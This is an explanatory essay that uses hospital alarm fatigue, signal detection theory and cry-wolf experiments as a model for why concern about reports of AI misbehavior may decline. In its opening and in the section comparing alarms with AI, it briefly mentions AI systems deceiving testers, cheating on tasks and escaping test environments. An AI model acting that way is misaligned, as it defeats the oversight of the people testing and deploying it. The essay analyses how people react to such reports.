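# Alarm Fatigue and Signal Detection Theory as Models of Declining Concern about AI Misbehavior

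## What alarm fatigue is and why it is compared with reactions to AI

People have alarm fatigue when they respond to alarms more slowly, more weakly or not at all after hearing many that needed no action. The term comes from hospitals, where monitors track a patient's heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Some writers now apply it to how people react to reports of AI systems that lie, cheat or break out of tests.

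For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed patients' rooms on a general ward of a children's hospital and judged whether each alarm required a clinician to act. About one in a hundred did. The researchers gave priority to nurses whose patients set off the most alarms, so this figure is not an average for the hospital. A nurse on the ward has two to four patients, and when a monitor sounds, her phone usually shows only a room number and the word "monitor". If she responds more slowly to the hundredth message than to the first, she may be adjusting sensibly to how rarely the alarms require action, or she may be putting a patient in danger.

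There is a decent case that the nurse is being sensible, since ninety-nine in a hundred walks to check an alarm take her away from other work for nothing. AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's agency for research on health care quality, says much the same about the warnings that pop up on clinicians' screens. Most have no clinical consequence, and in most cases clinicians should ignore them. But the primer also explains that clinicians then ignore the critical warnings too. In one case it describes, a teenager in hospital received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts", which was reasonable advice for the average alert.

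### Where the term came from

Sources differ on where alarm fatigue was first described. Issitt's encyclopedia entry *Alarm Fatigue* (2024) identifies the first documented study as a 1974 report by the Emergency Care Research Institute, an American patient safety organization, on machines for warming patients with hypothermia. The machines used blinking lights to indicate both normal operation and a risk of burns. Because the lights blinked continually, nurses stopped noticing the ones that meant danger. The editorial *Alarm fatigue*, by Brady, Landrigan and colleagues (2016), instead traces the idea to a commentary on intensive care units that Kerr and Hayes wrote more than three decades earlier. Neither source identifies who coined the phrase.

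Even the 1974 case is open to two explanations. The nurses may have seen so much blinking that they stopped looking, or they may have looked but found the blinking lights too similar to tell apart.

Wider attention came much later. According to Issitt, the death of a heart patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010 helped make alarm fatigue a national issue in the United States. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in the serious alarm-related events it had reviewed. Yet two years later, Bonafide and colleagues wrote that little empirical data supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals.

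The phrase has also spread outside medicine. Issitt describes construction workers who disable or ignore alarms that warn of heavy machinery nearby, and train dispatchers who hear thousands of alarms a week. A related term, "alert fatigue", describes the same problem with on-screen warnings, such as warnings about drug interactions. AHRQ notes that people rarely discussed alert fatigue before electronic health records became common.

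### A state of the person or a behavior

Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) looked for an agreed definition of alarm fatigue in 32 publications and did not find one. Their paper, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, is a scoping review, which maps a literature without grading the quality of the studies in it. Many of the publications described alarm fatigue only loosely, and they disagreed about whether it is caused by the number of alarms or by false or nonactionable ones.

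The definitions that Michels and colleagues collected also differ on whether alarm fatigue is a state or a behavior. Some describe a person's state, such as sensory overload, emotional strain or desensitization. Others describe what the person does, such as answering late, turning the volume down or switching the alarm off. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, whose wording appears in *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026), calls it a form of sensory overload that results in desensitization and missed alarms, which makes it a state with behavioral consequences. Michels and colleagues try to combine these elements in a working definition, which they call preliminary. In it, repeated exposure leads to overload, strain and "a gradual desensitization or reduced responsiveness", and these raise the risk of late or inadequate responses. The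 definition doesn't settle whether alarm fatigue is a state or a behavior, because the "or" allows both.

Whether alarm fatigue is defined as a state or a behavior affects what researchers measure. A questionnaire about stress measures a state, while timing nurses' responses to alarms measures a behavior, and the two need not agree. One nurse may feel worn down by the noise and still go to every patient at once, while another may feel calm but go slowly because she has learned that most brief dips in blood oxygen correct themselves. Questionnaires and scales were by far the most common method in the literature that Michels and colleagues reviewed.

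Some definitions also include an explanation. *The Effect of Alarm Fatigue on the Tendency to Make Medical Errors* (2025), a study of surgical intensive care nurses, defines alarm fatigue as a condition that brings, among other things, "a diminished ability to distinguish real threats". By that definition, a nurse who responds more slowly but still recognizes serious alarms does not have alarm fatigue, so no study could find that nurses with alarm fatigue can still recognize serious alarms. A definition based on behavior avoids this problem because researchers can measure a slower response without first deciding what caused it.

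### Valid alarms and actionable alarms

"False alarm" is the natural phrase for two different kinds of alarm that need no response. Some are wrong, as when a child kicks, the sensor on her foot slips, and the monitor registers a fall in oxygen that never happened. Others are accurate, as when a child's oxygen falls below the limit for a few seconds and then recovers.

Bonafide and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" for this reason. They call an alarm valid if it correctly identifies the patient's physiologic status. They call a valid alarm actionable if it leads to a clinical intervention or to a consultation with another clinician at the bedside, or if it should have done so but was unwitnessed or misinterpreted. The slipped sensor gives an invalid alarm, while the brief real dip gives a valid alarm that is not actionable. Clinicians often call the second kind a nuisance alarm,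 though "nonactionable true alarm" is more exact.

Studies define "nonactionable" differently. Bonafide and colleagues use it for every alarm that fails the test for an actionable alarm, including those caused by slipped sensors. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018) uses it only for alarms that are correct but need no intervention, such as those for transient low oxygen. Percentages of "nonactionable alarms" from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

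The definition of an actionable alarm also varies. Under the international standard for medical alarm systems, an alarm is actionable if it calls for an intervention, within a time that depends on the alarm's priority, to prevent or counteract a patient's physiological deterioration. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, adapted that standard so that software could label millions of past alarms from the records of a Berlin hospital. They count an alarm as actionable if staff intervened, but they don't count assessing the patient or changing the alarm limits as interventions. This is practical for a very large dataset, but an alarm for an emergency that everybody missed would be labeled as needing no action, whereas the Philadelphia team, with video to review, could count it as actionable. Any attempt to judge whether people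 are ignoring the right things has the same problem, because their own reactions are a poor measure of what deserved a reaction.

The remedies differ too, because nuisance alarms are accurate and better sensors won't prevent them. Brady, Landrigan and colleagues observe that changing the sensor leads more often may reduce invalid alarms, while nuisance alarms probably need something else, such as wider alarm limits.

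### Four outcomes and a base rate

Each time her phone buzzes, the nurse decides on incomplete evidence whether to respond. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the patient needs action and whether the nurse responds. Each has a name in signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions of this kind.

| | The patient needs action | The patient needs no action |
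| --- | --- | --- |
| The nurse responds | Hit | False alarm |
| The nurse does not respond | Miss | Correct rejection |

In the top right-hand cell, "false alarm" describes the nurse's response, not the monitor's alarm. If she hurries to a child whose oxygen dipped and has since recovered, the monitor's alarm was valid, but her trip still counts as a false alarm in the table. The monitor and the nurse are two detectors in sequence, each with its own hits and misses.

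The table doesn't show how often each column occurs. The share of cases in which the signal is really present is called the base rate, or prevalence. For the nurse on the ward, it is about one in a hundred. At that rate, ten of every thousand alarms matter. If she responds to all thousand, she scores ten hits and 990 false alarms. If she ignores them all, she scores 990 correct rejections and ten misses, so she is right 99 percent of the time but misses every alarm that matters. With a base rate this low, the share of correct decisions is almost useless for judging how well she does her job. A better assessment looks at each column separately and considers how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

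In practice, nurses mostly go to the patient later, or listen for a few seconds to find out whether the alarm stops, rather than either running or ignoring it. Delay gives them time to get more evidence, but the patient bears the risk in the meantime.

### The comparison with AI

AI misbehavior means an AI system acting against the instructions or intentions of its developers or users. A growing number of reports describe systems that deceived their testers, cheated on their tasks, or escaped the closed environments they were being tested in. Few of these incidents have led to serious harm. Some observers say that each new report provokes less reaction than the last.

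In the comparison with alarm fatigue, reports of AI misbehavior correspond to the alarms, and the people who read them (developers, officials, journalists, the public) correspond to the nurse. The distinction between valid and actionable alarms also applies. A report may accurately describe how a system lied to a tester in an artificial scenario, yet require no action today. It would then resemble an alarm for a brief dip in oxygen more than one caused by a slipped sensor. Someone who dismisses the report as a "false alarm" could mean that the event never happened, or that it happened and did not matter, and these claims have very different implications.

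The comparison has weak points. A nurse who reaches the bedside usually finds out within minutes whether the patient needed help, while the reader of an incident report may never learn whether the behavior was an early sign of something worse. Hospital staff also roughly agree on what counts as a response to an alarm. A response to a report of AI misbehavior might be a delayed release, a new regulation, a repair to the training process, or a few days of worried conversation, and nobody can time these as they would a nurse's response. The comparison also assumes that people react less to AI misbehavior than they used to, which could be wrong, or true of the press but not of specialists.

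### Three explanations for a weaker reaction

If reactions really have weakened, one explanation is that people now require more evidence before they respond. A nurse with this higher threshold waits to see whether a low-oxygen alarm clears, but responds immediately to an alarm that means a stopped heart. For *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed fifteen nurses and five nurse managers at a large hospital in Beijing, most of whom said that how quickly they responded depended on the possible consequences of the alarm. One nurse described an alarm she might leave for a while as "not a particularly urgent life-threatening" one. Similarly, a reader of AI news who has seen a dozen reports of deception in staged tests pays little attention to the next one, but would react immediately if a system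 deceived a hospital or a bank.

Another explanation is that people have become worse at telling serious cases from trivial ones. The interviews in Beijing suggest how that might look, although they concern poor discrimination in general and do not show a decline over time. One nurse manager admitted to not understanding some of the uncommon alarms, and another suspected that young nurses might think only the loud ones needed an answer. Liu and colleagues also recorded indistinguishable alarm sounds as a device fault, so the problem may lie in the device rather than the nurse. The parallel for AI is a reader who no longer distinguishes between reports and so reacts to a grave incident with as little concern as to a trivial one.

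In signal detection theory, a change in how much evidence someone requires before responding is a shift of criterion, and a loss in the ability to tell cases apart is a fall in sensitivity. Both can produce more misses, so it is impossible to tell from one missed emergency which has occurred. A nurse who requires more evidence misses more emergencies but also makes fewer unnecessary trips to the bedside. If she instead becomes worse at telling the alarms apart, she must miss more of the patients who need her to avoid the same number of unnecessary trips. Requiring more evidence can therefore be a sensible adjustment to a stream of trivial alarms, but it can also go too far, and where that point lies depends on how much harm a miss would do.

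People may also react less because the incidents have changed, even if their own standards have not. If a ward starts to admit healthier children, or a physician orders tighter alarm limits, more of the alarms will be trivial, and nurses who apply the same standard as before will respond to a smaller share of them. Reports of AI misbehavior could have changed in the same way, because developers who test more thoroughly will find more minor incidents to report. A reader who reacts less to minor incidents has not become less vigilant. Incidents could also have grown more serious while the reaction stayed level. Concern would then have fallen relative to the seriousness of the incidents, but a simple count of reactions would show no decline.

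Telling these possibilities apart requires grading the incidents independently of how people reacted to them. Bonafide and colleagues could do this on the ward because a physician reviewed the alarms afterward using video and the monitor's readings. Anyone who grades the seriousness of AI incidents will have read the same news as everyone else, so their grades may not be independent of the public reaction.

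## Signal detection theory: a stricter criterion or lost sensitivity

Suppose a reviewer knows, for every alarm on a ward, whether the patient needed action and whether the nurse responded. The reviewer can use signal detection theory to calculate the nurse's sensitivity and her criterion from those records. With both numbers, the reviewer can often work out why she has begun to respond less.

According to *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015), radar researchers developed the theory in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon adapted it to human decisions. The classic text is Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Macmillan and Creelman later wrote a practical guide. Its third edition, *Detection theory* (Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman, 2021), opens with a chapter on sensitivity and another on response bias, the usual name for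 a person's readiness to say yes or no.

### Two overlapping distributions

A nurse judges an alarm by which alarm it is, how long it has lasted and how the patient looked ten minutes ago. The theory assumes that she combines this evidence into a single number for how strongly it suggests that the patient needs her. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street who combines a sound like footsteps, a trace of perfume and a faint outline into one impression of whether a person is there.

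The strength of the evidence varies from one alarm to the next, even between patients in the same condition. Plotted by how worrying they seem to the nurse, the alarms that need no action form a bell curve called the noise distribution. The alarms that need action form a second bell curve further to the right, called the signal distribution. The curves overlap because some trivial alarms seem more worrying than some serious ones. In the standard version of the theory, both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement.

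The evidence varies by degree, but the nurse must either respond or not, so she uses a cutoff and responds to every alarm whose evidence exceeds it. The hit rate, H, is the share of the signal curve to the right of the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the noise curve to the right of it. Moving the cutoff to the right lowers both rates, and moving it to the left raises both. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that getting more hits and fewer false alarms at once requires evidence that separates the curves better.

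Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. Nobody can observe a nurse's curves directly, but the distance can be calculated from H and F using the function z(P), which gives the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion P of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.023) is about −2.

Put the peak of the noise curve at zero and the cutoff at a point k. Since a share F of the noise curve lies above k, k equals −z(F). The signal curve peaks at d′, and since a share H of it lies above k, the distance from k to that peak is z(H). Adding the two distances gives

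d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The position of the cutoff also needs a measure. The usual one, c, is the distance from the cutoff to the neutral point, halfway between the peaks, where the curves cross. The neutral point is at d′/2, so c is k − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the nurse leans toward not responding, and a negative c means that she leans toward responding.

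### One fall in hits, two causes

Suppose a nurse at first responds to 84 percent of the alarms that need action and 16 percent of those that don't. Her d′ is 1 − (−1), or 2, and her c is 0. Some months later her hit rate has fallen to 50 percent. Whether she has adopted a stricter criterion or lost sensitivity depends on how often she now responds to alarms that don't need action.

| | At first | Stricter criterion | Lost sensitivity |
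| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 2.3% | 16% |
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cutoff, measured from the noise peak | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If her false-alarm rate has fallen to 2.3 percent, her d′ is still 2. She can tell the alarms apart as well as before, but her cutoff is stricter by one standard deviation. If her false-alarm rate has stayed at 16 percent, her d′ has dropped to 1, and she is missing more patients while making just as many unnecessary trips. A reviewer who knows only that her hit rate has fallen from 84 to 50 percent can't tell which has happened.

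In the last row of the table, c rises from 0 to 0.5 in the lost-sensitivity column even though the cutoff has not moved relative to the noise. The signal curve has moved closer to the noise curve, which shifts the neutral point in the same direction and leaves the cutoff to the right of it. Landy measures the cutoff from the noise peak, and on that scale it stays at 1, but his measure of bias subtracts d′/2, so it also rises when d′ falls. A rise in c, which can look like a partial shift of criterion, therefore doesn't prove that anyone has decided to demand more evidence.

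A loss of sensitivity can also either raise false alarms or leave them steady, depending on where the nurse sets her cutoff as her discrimination gets worse. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe lost sensitivity as lowering hits and raising false alarms. That would happen if she moved her cutoff to keep it at the neutral point. With a d′ of 1, she would then have 69 percent hits and 31 percent false alarms.

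Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish a difference in sensitivity from a difference in criterion either. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares a person who has 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms with another who has 98 percent hits and 50 percent false alarms. Both have a d′ of 2, so they are equally sensitive. But on a test with equal numbers of signal and noise trials, the first gets 84 percent of the answers right and the second only 74 percent, because the second says yes much more readily.

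The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and the remedies developed for it would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe how radiologists in the 1940s sometimes disagreed on how to classify the same X-ray, partly because they used different cutoffs. Radiologists were then told to examine all the images with a lenient criterion, then re-examine the positive ones with a strict one.

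### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff. Each value of d′ has its own curve, so a person who changes only her criterion stays on the same curve, and she moves to a different one if her sensitivity changes. The curve for a d′ of 2 includes the nurse's original point, at 16 percent false alarms and 84 percent hits, and the point she reaches by becoming stricter, at 2.3 percent false alarms and 50 percent hits. It also includes the point for Wixted's person who says yes readily, at 50 percent false alarms and 98 percent hits. If the nurse instead loses sensitivity, her hit rate falls to 50 percent while her false-alarm rate stays at 16 percent. That point is directly below her original one, on the lower curve for a d′ of 1.

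Suppose someone shows the nurse pairs of past alarms, each with one that needed action and one that didn't, and asks her which one needed action. The proportion she gets right should equal the area under her curve, which is about 92 percent for a d′ of 2 and 76 percent for a d′ of 1. Because she has to pick one alarm from each pair, her reluctance to respond doesn't affect her score, and a drop from 92 to 76 percent would be good evidence of lost sensitivity.

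Confidence ratings are another way to trace the curve. If the nurse rates her worry about each alarm from 1 to 5, the analyst can count only the 5s as a yes, then the 4s and 5s, and so on. This gives four points on the curve from one set of alarms.

### How strict the criterion should be

So far nothing in the model determines where the cutoff ought to be. That depends on how common the signal is and on what each of the four outcomes is worth. Suppose the nurse has some evidence x about an alarm. If she responds, she gets the value of a hit or pays the cost of a false alarm. If she stays where she is, she gets the value of a correct rejection or pays the cost of a miss. On average, she does better by responding when

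P(signal, given x) × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > P(noise, given x) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)

The odds that the patient needs her, given x, are the odds before she had any evidence, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the height of the signal curve at x divided by the height of the noise curve at x. Substituting this and rearranging, she should respond whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

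β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

A β of 1 puts the cutoff at the neutral point, and a higher β makes it stricter. The best value of c, the measure used earlier, is ln(β)/d′.

Now take a base rate of 1 percent. The first bracket is 99, which strongly favors not responding. If all errors are equally bad and correct decisions have no value of their own, β is also 99, and a nurse with a d′ of 2 should set her cutoff far to the right. In 10,000 alarms she would make about 15 trips and miss about 90 of the 100 real emergencies. This policy minimizes the number of errors, but no hospital would accept it, because missing an emergency is much worse than walking to a room for nothing. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the second bracket is 1/100 and β is 0.99. The rarity of emergencies and the harm of missing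 one almost exactly cancel, so the best cutoff is essentially the neutral point where the nurse started, with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms.

So the rarity of serious alarms doesn't by itself justify responding less. But a *fall* in their base rate always raises the best criterion if the costs stay the same. If the base rate had earlier been 10 percent, with misses still 100 times as costly, the best policy would have been to respond to more than half of the trivial alarms to catch nearly 99 percent of the serious ones. When the base rate then fell to 1 percent, the nurse would have been right to cut back to responding to 84 percent of serious alarms and 16 percent of trivial ones. To justify a further drop to 50 percent of serious alarms and 2.3 percent of trivial ones, the base rate would have to fall to about one in 740.

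At a 1 percent base rate, the stricter nurse's rates of 50 percent hits and 2.3 percent false alarms are the best available only if a miss is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with where she began, she misses about three more emergencies in every thousand alarms and makes about 136 fewer unnecessary trips. That is an improvement only if a miss is less than about 40 times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

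Medical screening has the same structure. An appendix from the National Academies, the American advisory bodies on science and medicine, gives the example of a disease that affects 10 percent of the people screened, with a false positive that carries a risk of 0.05 years and a figure of 0.5 on the benefit side. The disease's rarity multiplies the criterion by nine and the stakes divide it by ten, which gives 0.90, near the middle of most ROC curves. Airport security is a more extreme case. A false alarm there means a more careful search of a suitcase and an annoyed passenger, as Landy notes, while a miss can mean a bomb on a plane. When bombs are very rare and very harmful, rarity and stakes push the criterion strongly in opposite directions, and a modest disagreement about the size of either moves the best cutoff a long way.

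Measurement alone can't determine how strict a criterion should be. Scurich (2022), applying the theory to aviation security, treats the acceptable trade-off between misses and false alarms as a value judgment. Two people could agree on how well a screener distinguishes bombs from harmless items and how rare bombs are, yet disagree about whether the screener is too strict. Improving discrimination is also separate from choosing a better threshold, and Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, recommend different methods for each.

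β describes what a person should do, and experimenters use its two brackets to change what people actually do. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (2026), one group saw nine times as many trials with the target as without it, while for another a miss cost five times more than a false alarm. Both arrangements push people toward saying "present". An older study of listeners waiting for occasional sounds, *The Effects of Values and Costs on the Detection and Identification* of signals, found that changing the costs of errors moved the listeners' criterion and left d′ as it was. This is what the theory predicts. People don't follow the formula exactly, though. Typically, Landy reports, they move their criterion in the right direction but not as far as they should, perhaps because they work with distorted estimates of the probabilities.

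Because the best c is the logarithm of β, divided by d′, a person whose β is above 1 should become stricter when her sensitivity falls. For the nurse with a d′ of 2, the best rates were 50 percent hits and 2.3 percent false alarms. If her d′ drops to 1 and the costs and base rate stay the same, her best criterion would lead her to respond to only 7 percent of the serious alarms, since her evidence is too poor to justify most trips. A stricter criterion can therefore be a reasonable response to lost sensitivity, so the two are not always rival explanations.

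### A good detector can still be wrong most of the time

A nurse with a respectable d′ of 2 might respond to 84 percent of serious alarms and 16 percent of trivial ones. If 1 percent of alarms are serious, then out of a thousand alarms she will respond to about eight of the ten serious ones and about 158 of the 990 trivial ones. Only 5 percent of her trips will be to patients who need her. This share is the positive predictive value. If serious and trivial alarms were equally common, it would be 84 percent, though her skill would be the same.

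The same calculation applies to a machine. If a monitor with the same hit and false-alarm rates checks patients who are in danger 1 percent of the time, about 95 percent of its alarms will be false. It still discriminates exactly as well as a monitor that is right 84 percent of the time on a ward full of very sick patients, so the high share of false alarms doesn't show that it is a bad monitor. The monitor's predictive value then becomes the base rate for whoever answers it, so a nurse responding to its alarms starts with odds of 19 to 1 against any alarm being real.

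Changes in predictive value can also mislead the nurse. If she becomes stricter, the share of her trips that are useful rises from 5 to 18 percent, and she may feel that her judgment has improved even though she now misses half of the emergencies. If she loses sensitivity, that share falls from 5 to 3 percent, which she would hardly notice.

### What the model assumes

All of these calculations depend on knowing whether a signal was present. The theory applies, as Anderson puts it, where someone can compare the response with the "actual presence or absence of the target". In a laboratory, the experimenter knows because she decided which trials would contain a signal. On a ward, a reviewer has to judge, and the reviewer's mistakes look like mistakes by the nurse. For many reports of AI misbehavior, nobody yet knows whether the misbehavior occurred.

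The model also assumes that the curves and the cutoff stay fixed while the analyst collects data. Suppose the nurse has 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms for half of a month and, after a run of trivial alarms, 50 percent hits and 2.3 percent false alarms for the other half. Her d′ is 2 throughout. If each half has the same mix of alarms and the analyst pools the month, her rates are 67 percent hits and about 9 percent false alarms, which gives a d′ of less than 1.8. The change in her criterion then looks like a loss of sensitivity. According to Landy, experiments contradict the assumption that people hold their criterion steady even within a single block of trials.

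At a 1 percent base rate, only ten of a thousand alarms are serious, and the estimate of the hit rate rests entirely on those ten. A nurse with a true hit rate of 84 percent will catch seven or fewer of them about one time in five. Her measured d′ would then be about 1.5 or lower by chance alone.

Stanislaw and Todorov regard another assumption, that the two curves have equal spread, as particularly suspect. Testing it requires ratings or several different cutoffs, because a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough. If the spreads are equal, the ROC curve plotted as z scores should be a straight line with a slope of 1. Swets reviewed real ROC curves and found that the lines are straight but the slopes vary. Serious alarms may well be more varied than trivial ones. If the signal curve is 1.5 times as wide as the noise curve, moving the cutoff from 1 to 2 lowers hits from 75 to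 50 percent and false alarms from 16 to 2.3 percent. The standard formula then gives a d′ of 1.7 before the move and 2 after it, although only the cutoff has changed.

Finally, the model classifies each event as signal or noise, but real alarms vary in severity. A nurse who ignores ten mild problems can have the same hit rate as one who ignores ten cardiac arrests.

### False signs of lost sensitivity

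Two problems can make a stricter criterion, or simple inattention, look like lost sensitivity. The first is a false-alarm rate that is already at or near zero. A stricter criterion typically shows up as a drop in both hits and false alarms, but in this case only hits can visibly drop. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that a stricter criterion and lost sensitivity then become indistinguishable.

The error can be large. Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 4 and sets her cutoff three standard deviations above the noise peak. She has 84 percent hits and about 0.1 percent false alarms. If she raises the cutoff by one standard deviation, her hits fall to 50 percent and her false alarms to about three in 100,000. With 100 noise trials at each cutoff, the experimenter will most likely count no false alarms at either. Since z(0) is minus infinity, the formula then gives no finite d′. A common repair,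 which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to substitute half a false alarm, or a rate of 0.5 percent. The estimated d′ then falls from 3.6 to 2.6, although the true d′ is still 4, because the repair assigns the same false-alarm rate to both cutoffs.

Switching to a different statistic may not help. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes simulations of A′, a popular alternative that doesn't assume bell curves. A′ fell when the criterion moved away from neutral in either direction, even though true sensitivity had not changed. It's better to design the task so the problem doesn't arise. The paper cites advice from Swets and Kristofferson (1970) to use signals weak enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2 and to aim for a false-alarm rate above about 2 percent. Experimenters can adjust their signals this way, but a hospital can't reasonably make its emergencies harder to recognize.

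The other problem is lapses. An observer who looks away, daydreams or falls asleep stops responding for a while, so her hit and false-alarm rates fall by the same proportion. Suppose the nurse with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent misses about 40 percent of her alarms because she doesn't notice them, but judges the rest as before. Her hit rate falls to 50 percent and her false-alarm rate to 9.5 percent. The formulas give a d′ of 1.3 and a c of 0.66, so she appears both less discriminating and more reluctant to respond, though neither is true of the alarms she noticed. Klein and Feltmate make this point about long watches in general, and researchers still dispute how much of the lost sensitivity in real experiments is an artifact of floor effects and lapses.

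Including some signals that no attentive person could mistake helps identify lapses of attention. A nurse who has adopted a stricter criterion or has trouble with borderline cases will still respond to a flat heart trace when the patient is visibly unconscious. If she misses a good share of alarms like that, she probably wasn't attending to them, and better training in telling alarms apart would do little for her.

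## Laboratory experiments with unreliable alarms

Experimenters can set how often an alarm is right and randomly assign people to a more or less reliable one, which would be hard to do in a hospital. Psychologists have used such experiments for more than forty years to study the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings.

### Cancelled threats

In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then observed their fear and protective behavior when he threatened them again. In one version, they had three minutes to protect themselves, divided by warnings A, B and C. Most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began, when they knew least about the new threat and their memory of an earlier false alarm could therefore influence them most.

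False alarms affected both fear and protective behavior, and Breznitz looked for a way to separate the two effects. In an earlier experiment, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did another stressful task, which ended thirty seconds before the shock was due. Their heart rates then indicated less fear than those of the people who had only waited, even though the shock was equally certain for both groups. A calmer reaction to a warning therefore doesn't prove that a person has come to see the warning as less reliable.

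### Slower responses and fewer responses

Later experimenters replaced the shock with points or money and varied the alarm's positive predictive value. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had people do a tracking task while responding to warnings, and used bonuses and penalties to reward both accurate tracking and fast responses. People responded quickly when the predictive value was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate values, response times formed a fast cluster and a slow one, so an average would describe few of the actual responses. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that quick responses predominated when at least 39 percent of the warnings were real, and slow ones predominated at 25 percent, the lowest value that Getty and colleagues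 tested.

Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" for the payoffs. Participants who slowed down did so to protect their tracking scores when most warnings were false. If late responses had carried a heavier penalty, participants should have stayed quick at lower predictive values, so 39 percent is not a general threshold for the cry-wolf effect.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) also counted how many alarms people answered. In their experiment, 138 students worked on a demanding coordination task while alarms of three levels of urgency went off, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students answered roughly in proportion to the alarms' reliability, so if three-quarters of the alarms were true, they answered about three-quarters of them. Psychologists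 call this probability matching. The other 10 percent or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

### Why matching is a poor policy

Suppose 75 of every 100 alarms are real and a student has no other evidence about any of them. If she answers three-quarters of them at random, she will correctly answer about 56 real alarms and correctly ignore about 6 false ones, for roughly 62 correct decisions. If she answers every alarm, she will make 75 correct decisions. If only 25 in 100 are real, matching that rate by answering a quarter of them at random again gives about 62 correct decisions, and ignoring every alarm gives 75.

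When all the alarms look alike, the expected gain from answering is the same for each, so a nurse should answer them all if the gain is positive and none if it is negative. Answering a random share of them does equally well only when the gain is exactly zero. This is true even if a miss is worse than a false alarm, although the difference can change whether she should answer all or none. If the two errors are equally bad, the gain is zero when half the alarms are real. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the gain is zero when one in 101 is real, so a nurse who knew only that one alarm in 100 was real should still answer every one.

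The argument fails if some alarms seem more worrying than others, because a participant should then respond only to alarms that seem worrying enough to pass a cutoff, as in signal detection theory. Her overall response rate might equal the share of real alarms by coincidence, even though she was not matching her responses to that share.

*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* tested another possible explanation, that people match because they suspect a pattern in the outcomes and are trying to find it. People still matched when money was at stake and there was no pattern to exploit. Many of the matchers rated the all-or-none strategy as better once the experimenters described it. On the cognitive reflection test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, matchers scored lower than people who used the all-or-none strategy. Matching seems to be a first intuition that people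 can correct but often don't.

### What individuals did

Manzey and colleagues used a wider range of reliabilities and looked at each person's strategy as well as the average. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an automatic detector judged each container of the finished product and showed a green or red light. For all five groups, the detector caught 80 percent of the bad containers and gave a false alarm for 40 percent of the good ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. Only the base rate of bad containers differed between groups, ranging from roughly 5 to 80 percent, which raised the predictive value of a red light from 0.1 to 0.9.

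The students practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of the detector's true performance. After that they made 200 decisions without the buzzer. They earned two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one.

On average, the groups with poor alarms seemed to match their response rate to the alarms' accuracy. In the second half of the test, the students whose alarms were right 10 percent of the time answered about 16 percent of them. But individuals behaved quite differently from the average. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, three answered nearly all of them, and 16 answered some and ignored others. This last group tended to answer more often than matching would predict. When 10 percent of the alarms were real, they answered 20 percent, which would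 make about 74 percent of their decisions correct, compared with 90 percent if they had ignored every alarm. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms. The reluctance lost them points in the experiment, but it could be good judgment on a hospital ward, where a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary trip.

Across all five groups, 35 of the 56 students used an all-or-none strategy, a much larger share than the 10 percent that Bliss and colleagues reported. Practice and the table of exact figures may explain part of the difference.

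These students could never tell real red lights from false ones, because every red light looked the same. When they answered fewer alarms, only their readiness to respond could have changed. Experiments of this kind can therefore show a cry-wolf effect, but they can't show whether false alarms also damage discrimination.

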